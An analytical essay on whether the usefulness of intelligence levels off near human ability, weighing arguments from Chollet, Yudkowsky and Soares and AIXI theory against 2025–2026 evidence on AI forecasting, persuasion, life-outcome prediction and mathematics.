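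Those improvements came largely from better machines, but better reasoning can save effort too, as Machin's formula for pi did. It can also save materials. For example, an engineer might find a way to build an equally strong bridge with a third less steel. If the task is only to build a bridge that stands up, the extra skill gains nothing, but it still saves money on steel.

These savings have limits too. If a new drug takes three years of thinking and seven years of trials, a reasoner that thought instantly would still need seven years, unless it could also shorten the trials. Speed can also have a point of enough, since hardly anyone would benefit from a robot that solved the cube in a hundredth of a second.

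### Small advantages that compound

Gwern's other objection is that a small advantage can grow if someone keeps it for long enough. One of his examples is an investor who earns an extra 1% a year. Over 50 years, £1,000 grows to about £29,500 at 7% a year and to about £46,900 at 8%, which is 59% more.

Advantages can also multiply within a single project. Gwern suggests that a scientist's output may be the product of factors such as motivation, intelligence and creativity, so that a small improvement in each produces a large one overall. Someone who was 10% better on each of seven such factors would produce about 1.95 times as much (1.1⁷).

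Narrow profit margins can also multiply a small improvement, without a wait of years, as long as there is still room to improve. Suppose a delivery company spends £97 for every £100 it earns. Cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit from £3 to £3.97, or by nearly a third. But if its routes were already within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, as the world tour of 1.9 million cities was, perfect routes would raise its profit by at most about 1.5%.

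Compounding rarely continues at the same rate for long. As a fund grows, its own trades move prices against it, and rivals copy methods that work. A scientist who is better at everything may still have to wait for the same telescope as other scientists. These are good reasons to doubt that a small lead in intelligence would grow without limit, but they don't show that premise 4 is true, because a lead that stops growing can still be worth having.

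### Aims that grow

When people can do something well enough, they often start wanting something harder, as engineers did in going from Boulton's steam-engine cylinder to the mirrors in chip-making machines. The forum poster asks what extra intelligence could accomplish once engineering on the scale of the universe is as easy as tying shoelaces. The poster assumes people would have no harder aims left by then.

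Strictly speaking, a new aim is a new task, so premise 4 could be true of each task separately. But the poster's conclusion that intelligence eventually has nothing left to do also requires worthwhile tasks to run out, and finite physical laws don't show that they will. Bigger aims don't always take more intelligence, though. A company that wants a hundred identical warehouses instead of one mostly needs more land, materials and workers.

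Even if each new achievement is worth less than the one before, the total value may never stop growing. Yampolskiy gives a mathematical example, the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

The terms of the harmonic series (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) keep shrinking, but their sum eventually passes any number you choose. The sum grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20. Returns to intelligence could be endless in this sense and still be too small for anybody to notice.

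### 60,000 conditions and a trillion prescriptions

The poster's main example of a task with a point of enough was medicine, because doctors know of only about 60,000 conditions. But that isn't the same as 60,000 problems. Patients can have several conditions at once, and 60,000 conditions make about 1.8 billion pairs. Doctors also combine treatments. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 20,000 prescription products, and the number of ways to choose three from 20,000 is

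20,000 × 19,999 × 19,998 / 6 ≈ 1.3 trillion,

before anyone considers doses or timing.

Very few of those combinations matter. Many of the products are different strengths or brands of the same drug. With about 2,000 distinct active ingredients, the number of trios falls to 1.3 billion. For a particular illness, perhaps 30 drugs are worth considering, and they make only 4,060 trios.

A doctor wouldn't have to learn the effect of each trio of drugs separately if it could be predicted from the effects of single drugs and pairs. In 2016 Anat Zimmer and colleagues measured how pairs of antibiotics and pairs of cancer drugs affected cells, and could predict the effects of larger combinations from the results. But in 2018 Elif Tekin and colleagues tested mixtures of up to five antibiotics on bacteria and found that interactions involving three or more drugs were more common than expected. Both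 groups worked with cells in a laboratory, and nobody knows how common unexpected interactions are in patients.

Understanding a problem can also replace most of the search for a solution. Since the mid-1990s, doctors have treated HIV with three drugs at a time, an approach they found without trying every trio. The virus mutates quickly and soon becomes resistant to a single drug. But if one virus in 10,000 resisted each drug, and the resistances were independent, only one in a trillion would resist all three.

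So 1.3 trillion overstates the difficulty of medicine and 60,000 understates it, though probably by less. Neither number measures how much intelligence a doctor needs. For some illnesses, ordinary doctors are already at the point of enough. Penicillin reliably treats strep throat, and a much cleverer doctor would prescribe the same thing. But an 80-year-old with five conditions may be taking ten drugs, which could interact in 45 pairs and 120 trios, and probably nobody has ever run a trial of that exact mixture. A doctor who could predict how those drugs would act together might do much better than today's doctors.

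## How far above human performance the limits lie

Premise 5 is that the level beyond which more intelligence gains nothing is close enough to human ability, or to the ability of machines people might build, to matter. A patient taking ten drugs would gain little from a superintelligent doctor if that level is just above today's best doctors, but might gain a great deal if it is far above them.

How far people are from a task's limit is hard to measure, because we know the limit only in special cases such as solved games. The usual substitute is to compare people with machines, which is much more informative when the machine wins. If a machine clearly beats the best people when both have the same information, those people were below the limit. If it only matches them, both may have reached the limit, or the machine may still be improving and go on to surpass them.

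### The case for a near ceiling

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than something like height that can grow without limit. The ratio describes how efficiently a reasoner turns experience into the ability to handle new situations, so a better reasoner needs fewer examples to learn the same thing. Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, more polishing hardly changes it. The economist Noah Smith quotes Chollet in a July 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion.

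Chollet grants that clever people are not quite at the bound and that machines will be faster and remember more. He thinks people can get most of those advantages by using tools.

A limit on performance can exist and still be far above human performance. Suppose a perfect learner needs 100 examples to learn a skill. That is about 9% fewer than a talented person needs if the person needs 110, but 99% fewer if the person needs 10,000. Chollet's posts, as Smith quotes them, include no measurement that we could use to tell which case we are in.

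Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, supports Chollet with scores from ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed so that each rule has to be worked out from a few examples. People score about 85%, and Towell says AI systems score much lower. His claim about AI is out of date for the original puzzles, on which the ARC Prize Foundation has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the model had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its score doesn't show that it learns more efficiently than a person.

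Towell objects that tools don't make up for a small working memory. A notebook can store 500 facts, which form 124,750 pairs, but its owner can still think about only around seven facts at once. Towell's example is protein folding, where thousands of parts of a molecule affect each other at the same time. Biologists with supercomputers struggled for decades to predict the resulting shapes before DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to do it. This is a good reason to doubt that a person with a notebook is equivalent to a machine with a large working memory. It doesn't show that the machine has a better conversion ratio, since AlphaFold learned from a huge collection of structures that people had already measured.

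In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more testable claim that machines can far surpass people on relatively few practical mental tasks. They argue that on many others, most of the remaining error is *irreducible error*, which no method could remove given the available data, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

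For a yes-or-no event, there is a simple formula for irreducible error. Let p be the chance of the event given all the available evidence, and q the probability that a forecaster states. If the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the part that better reasoning could remove. If p is 30%, a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of 0.21. Someone who says 40% gets 0.22, and someone who says 50% gets 0.25. The forecaster who says 40% scores only about 5% worse than the perfect one, so it takes many questions to tell them apart. Because nobody observes p, we can't tell from a forecaster's record alone how much of the penalty was irreducible.

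Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Smith had suggested a similar limit himself in 2025. He wrote that the mathematician Terence Tao sounds superhuman when he talks about mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary person when he talks about where to have lunch. AI might overtake Tao at mathematics without ever becoming much better than thoughtful people at choosing a restaurant, because there may be no way to choose one much better than they do.

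But even if individual human intelligence is near its limit, Smith expects machines to bring large gains. People can build more machines whenever they can afford them, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates. Machines could also learn the small tricks that make a company good at something, like those behind the ZEISS mirrors. For example, a rare-earth refinery could record everything its workers and equipment do, and an AI could use the recordings to suggest many small improvements for the workers to try.

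Smith's third reason is that machines may find what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for anyone to write down or teach. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation and made little progress, yet language models can now converse. Smith suggests that economies or turbulent air might also follow cloud laws.

He presents this as an advantage of memory rather than intelligence, but it still matters for premise 5. If a machine can find a useful pattern that no group of people could find in data they already have, then human performance on that task was below the limit. Smith accepts this and says that Chollet would be wrong if cloud laws are common.

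### The case for a distant ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the limits are very far away. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare the brain with what physics allows. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Suppose a computer needed 1,000 switches, one after another, to do the work of a single firing. With a billion switches a second, it would still be

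10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

times faster than the brain, and could do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what is physically possible. It leaves out the work a neuron does in deciding whether to fire, although they would be surprised if that took many more than 1,000 steps in a row.

The brain is also far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Its synapses, the connections between neurons, pass on about 10¹⁵ signals a second. A signal isn't the same thing as an erased bit, but the number of signals is several million times smaller.

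These comparisons make it very unlikely that the brain is the best possible thinking machine. They are weaker evidence of what a better one could achieve, because that also depends on the task. A mind 10,000 times faster than ours couldn't predict the thirtieth bounce of a pinball or lose less often at tic-tac-toe than a careful child. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a small advantage can be decisive, citing the Spanish conquistadors. But the conquistadors' victories are poor evidence about small differences in intelligence, because they also had steel, horses, many local allies and diseases to which the people they attacked had no immunity.

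*From AGI to ASI*, from Google DeepMind, requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper lists limits that would apply even to this system, including physical law, computational difficulty, missing knowledge and the slow pace of real experiments. Logic is another limit, since some questions have no computable answer. So is the handling of matter, since some arrangements of atoms may be impossible to build with finite space and energy.

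The DeepMind researchers add that it is hard to predict from these limits which concrete feats are possible, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. Pointing to the speed of light or the speed of transistors, for example, doesn't show whether ageing is curable.

### The highest possible score

Hutter's theory contains an exact maximum for intelligence, so it might seem to settle how much room there is above humans. The Legg–Hutter score of a reasoner π is

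Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, with every possible way of giving rewards. V is the total reward the reasoner can expect in that environment, scaled to at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

AIXI, the reasoner with the highest score, starts by giving each environment that same weight. After each observation, it updates the weights by the rules of probability and then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its future.

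Suppose there were only two environments, each with two levers and ten turns. In the first, which takes three bits to describe, the left lever gives a reward of 0.1 each turn. In the second, which takes five bits, the right lever gives that reward. The environments have weights of 1/8 and 1/32.

| Strategy | Reward in the first environment | Reward in the second environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
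| Always pull right | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Always pull left | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Try right first, switch if it doesn't pay | 0.9 | 1 | 0.144 |
| Try left first, switch if it doesn't pay | 1 | 0.9 | 0.153 |

AIXI would follow the last strategy. In the second environment it does worse than a reasoner that always pulls the right lever, but no strategy has a better average.

The theory also limits how much anyone can learn from data. AIXI predicts with Solomonoff induction. If the process that produces a sequence of bits takes K bits to describe, the squared errors in the method's probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 × K, however long the sequence continues. No other method makes fewer errors on average across all the environments, so this is an optimum of the kind Chollet had in mind.

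The measure doesn't help much in estimating how far above human performance the practical limits lie, because nobody has calculated a human's score, and nobody could. The sum has infinitely many terms, no program can calculate K in general, and the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Most of the environments are also unrelated to anything people want.

AIXI's biggest advantage is unlimited computing, so it would immediately solve even the dinner puzzle with 5,000 guests. *From AGI to ASI* notes that brute-force approximations to AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing to improve their scores steadily. A person could therefore perform far below AIXI and still be close to the best any physical machine could do.

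### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has been tested most thoroughly. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares AI systems, or bots, with professional forecasters who have excellent records. From January to April 2026, ten professionals answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to car sales. The bots answered the same questions without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the ten professionals into one team and the ten bots with the best results on other questions into another.

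On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and q is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Questions | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| January to April 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

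A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By 2026 the difference was about 1%, too small to distinguish from luck. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often had larger margins on the questions they won. Nine of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot.

Other contests had similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all came from a single round in 2024, so the institute was comparing new AI systems with old human results. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts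 and so has an interest in the answer.

The Metaculus Cup compares current forecasts from people and bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI superforecasters are here* reports that in July, forecasters on the site gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts made years ahead.

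None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not *meaningfully* outperform trained people, because so far it has only roughly matched them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, but for forecasting only "soon to be" is defensible. If human forecasters are near the limit, AI systems should now stop improving, but the trend Astral Codex Ten describes would take them well past the best people by mid-2027. According to the blog, there should be a decisive answer by about mid-2028.

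Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters were therefore well below the limit of forecasting accuracy, even if superforecasters were close to it.

Dominus (2026) looked at ForecastBench questions that came with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, human and AI, and none had reliably beaten the prices they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. Market prices may therefore be close to the best possible forecasts on such questions, but they aren't a proven limit, because a better-informed trader could improve on them.

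AI forecasters have also been tested less on the questions that would help most with decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Persuasion

There is stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

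This counts strongly against the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion in general. A debating champion has practised for years against other experts, and a factor of three is much more than a marginal improvement. The narrower claim about persuading people to act against their own interests is harder to judge. Giving money away leaves the donor poorer, but many donors are glad they gave. Talking someone into a ruinous investment would be a clearer case, but researchers can't ethically run that experiment with real savings.

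*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, suggests that some of the advantage comes from supplying many factual claims. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A person who could recall or invent relevant claims as quickly might close part of the gap without understanding other people any better.

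### Life outcomes

The best evidence for a low ceiling comes from sociology. The Fragile Families study followed thousands of American children born around 2000, mostly to unmarried parents, and interviewed their families repeatedly. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a contest that used the study's data. Contestants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. They also received the outcomes for half of the families to train their models.

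The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had kept secret, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The best of 160 teams reached only about 0.2 for the child's school grades and for the family's material hardship. For the other four outcomes, including whether the family had been evicted, the best scores were around 0.05. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the truth, as we would expect if the teams had all extracted roughly the same limited information.

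In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including Salganik, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why prediction had failed. They divided the errors into two kinds. Some were irreducible with the data the contestants had, because the cause came after the last interview or because the survey had measured it badly or not at all. The rest were *learning error*, which arises because a model trained on about 2,100 families and nearly 13,000 variables can't learn every real pattern in the data.

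Only irreducible error limits a superintelligence that has to work with the same data. Learning error might shrink for a reasoner that, like people, already knew a lot about families from other sources. Nobody knows how much of the total error is of each kind. The contest took place in 2017, before today's language models existed, so it is weak evidence about what a much more capable reasoner would achieve.

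It also included no predictions from social workers or teachers, so it provides no human score against which to measure possible improvement. But it is a good reason not to assume that detailed records of a life make its future predictable. A superintelligence trying to predict which children would struggle at fifteen would probably gain more by asking new questions than by analyzing the existing answers for longer.

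### Mathematics

Mathematics has no measurement error and no missing facts, so irreducible error can't limit it. It is also where AI made its most striking advances in 2026. Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture is about lists of polynomials that turn one set of numbers into another. A standard calculation, the Jacobian determinant, shows whether such a list can be reversed near a given point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another list of polynomials can reverse the first everywhere.

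Finding an explicit counterexample was difficult, but confirming one only requires calculating the determinant and checking that two different inputs give the same output. According to Smith, Tao used AI to help him understand the solution.

Other results are harder to check, and their status varies:

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| A flow under an outside force, described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down in finite time | *From AGI to ASI* calls it a proof, citing OpenAI, whose model produced it |
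| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Two candidate disproofs with Lean versions, under independent review |
| The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, is true | Proposed proof with a Lean version |
| 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 | Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the others could contain errors |

How long a problem has been open is a poor guide to its difficulty. Some famous problems have fairly short solutions that everybody missed, and many obscure ones stay open because hardly anyone has tried them. Smith says the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős are now almost easy for the best AI models, but some of those problems had received far more attention than others. Solving a neglected one may show only that mathematicians hadn't had time to work on it.

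If many able people looked for a solution to a famous problem and missed it, however, they were below the ceiling whether the solution was long or short. They also had computers, libraries and decades to work together. If the Jacobian result is right, it therefore counts against Chollet's view, at least in mathematics, that people with good tools are nearly as capable as possible. Smith's guess about restaurants remains untested, and it isn't clear how to test it.

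### Better reasoning, or more of it?

Some of these victories may come from speed, a larger working memory or perfect copying rather than better reasoning. These advantages would help digital minds even if each thought no better than a person. Forecasting shows the effect of speed most clearly.

In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that he thinks language models generally have worse judgment than people. In his view, their main advantage is that they can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, whereas a human forecaster without time to do that has to rely on intuition.

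Speed also explains much of the money that AI forecasters have made. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Astral Codex Ten points out that a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for small mistakes, more than a person has time for. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat this, because his system had already taken most of the easy money.

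An experiment could separate reasoning from research by giving people and machines the same file of evidence, letting the people take as long as they wanted, and forbidding both to look anything up. If the machines still won, better reasoning would be the likely explanation. The Metaculus tournaments don't do this. Their results show that AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals, but not that they understand the evidence equally well.

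A larger working memory is harder to separate from intelligence, since holding more facts in mind at once can reveal new patterns. It might also keep a machine from learning to simplify. *From AGI to ASI* describes an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and communicate so little. A machine without that restriction might have less need for such models.

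The value of extra copies depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. Suppose one attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and a computer can check the result. A hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and 500 have more than 99%. A mediocre mathematician with enough copies could therefore match a brilliant one on problems like this, as long as each copy tried something different.

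Forecasters can't check their answers in advance, so they have to average them instead. If n forecasters are equally good, and the correlation between their errors is r, the average of their forecasts has

r + (1 − r) / n

times the squared error of a single forecaster. With r at 0.8, ten forecasters have 82% of the error of one, and a million still have 80%. Copies of one model share most of their mistakes, so r is likely to be high. Metaculus found a similar pattern with bots from different developers. Against the professional team, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of between two and ten bots scored around −2. Beyond ten, the scores got worse as weaker bots joined.

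Copies and speed can still change a great deal without improving the best answer. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, whereas the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. A charity that could never have hired a team of superforecasters could then consult an equally accurate AI forecaster before every decision, even if no forecaster ever became more accurate.
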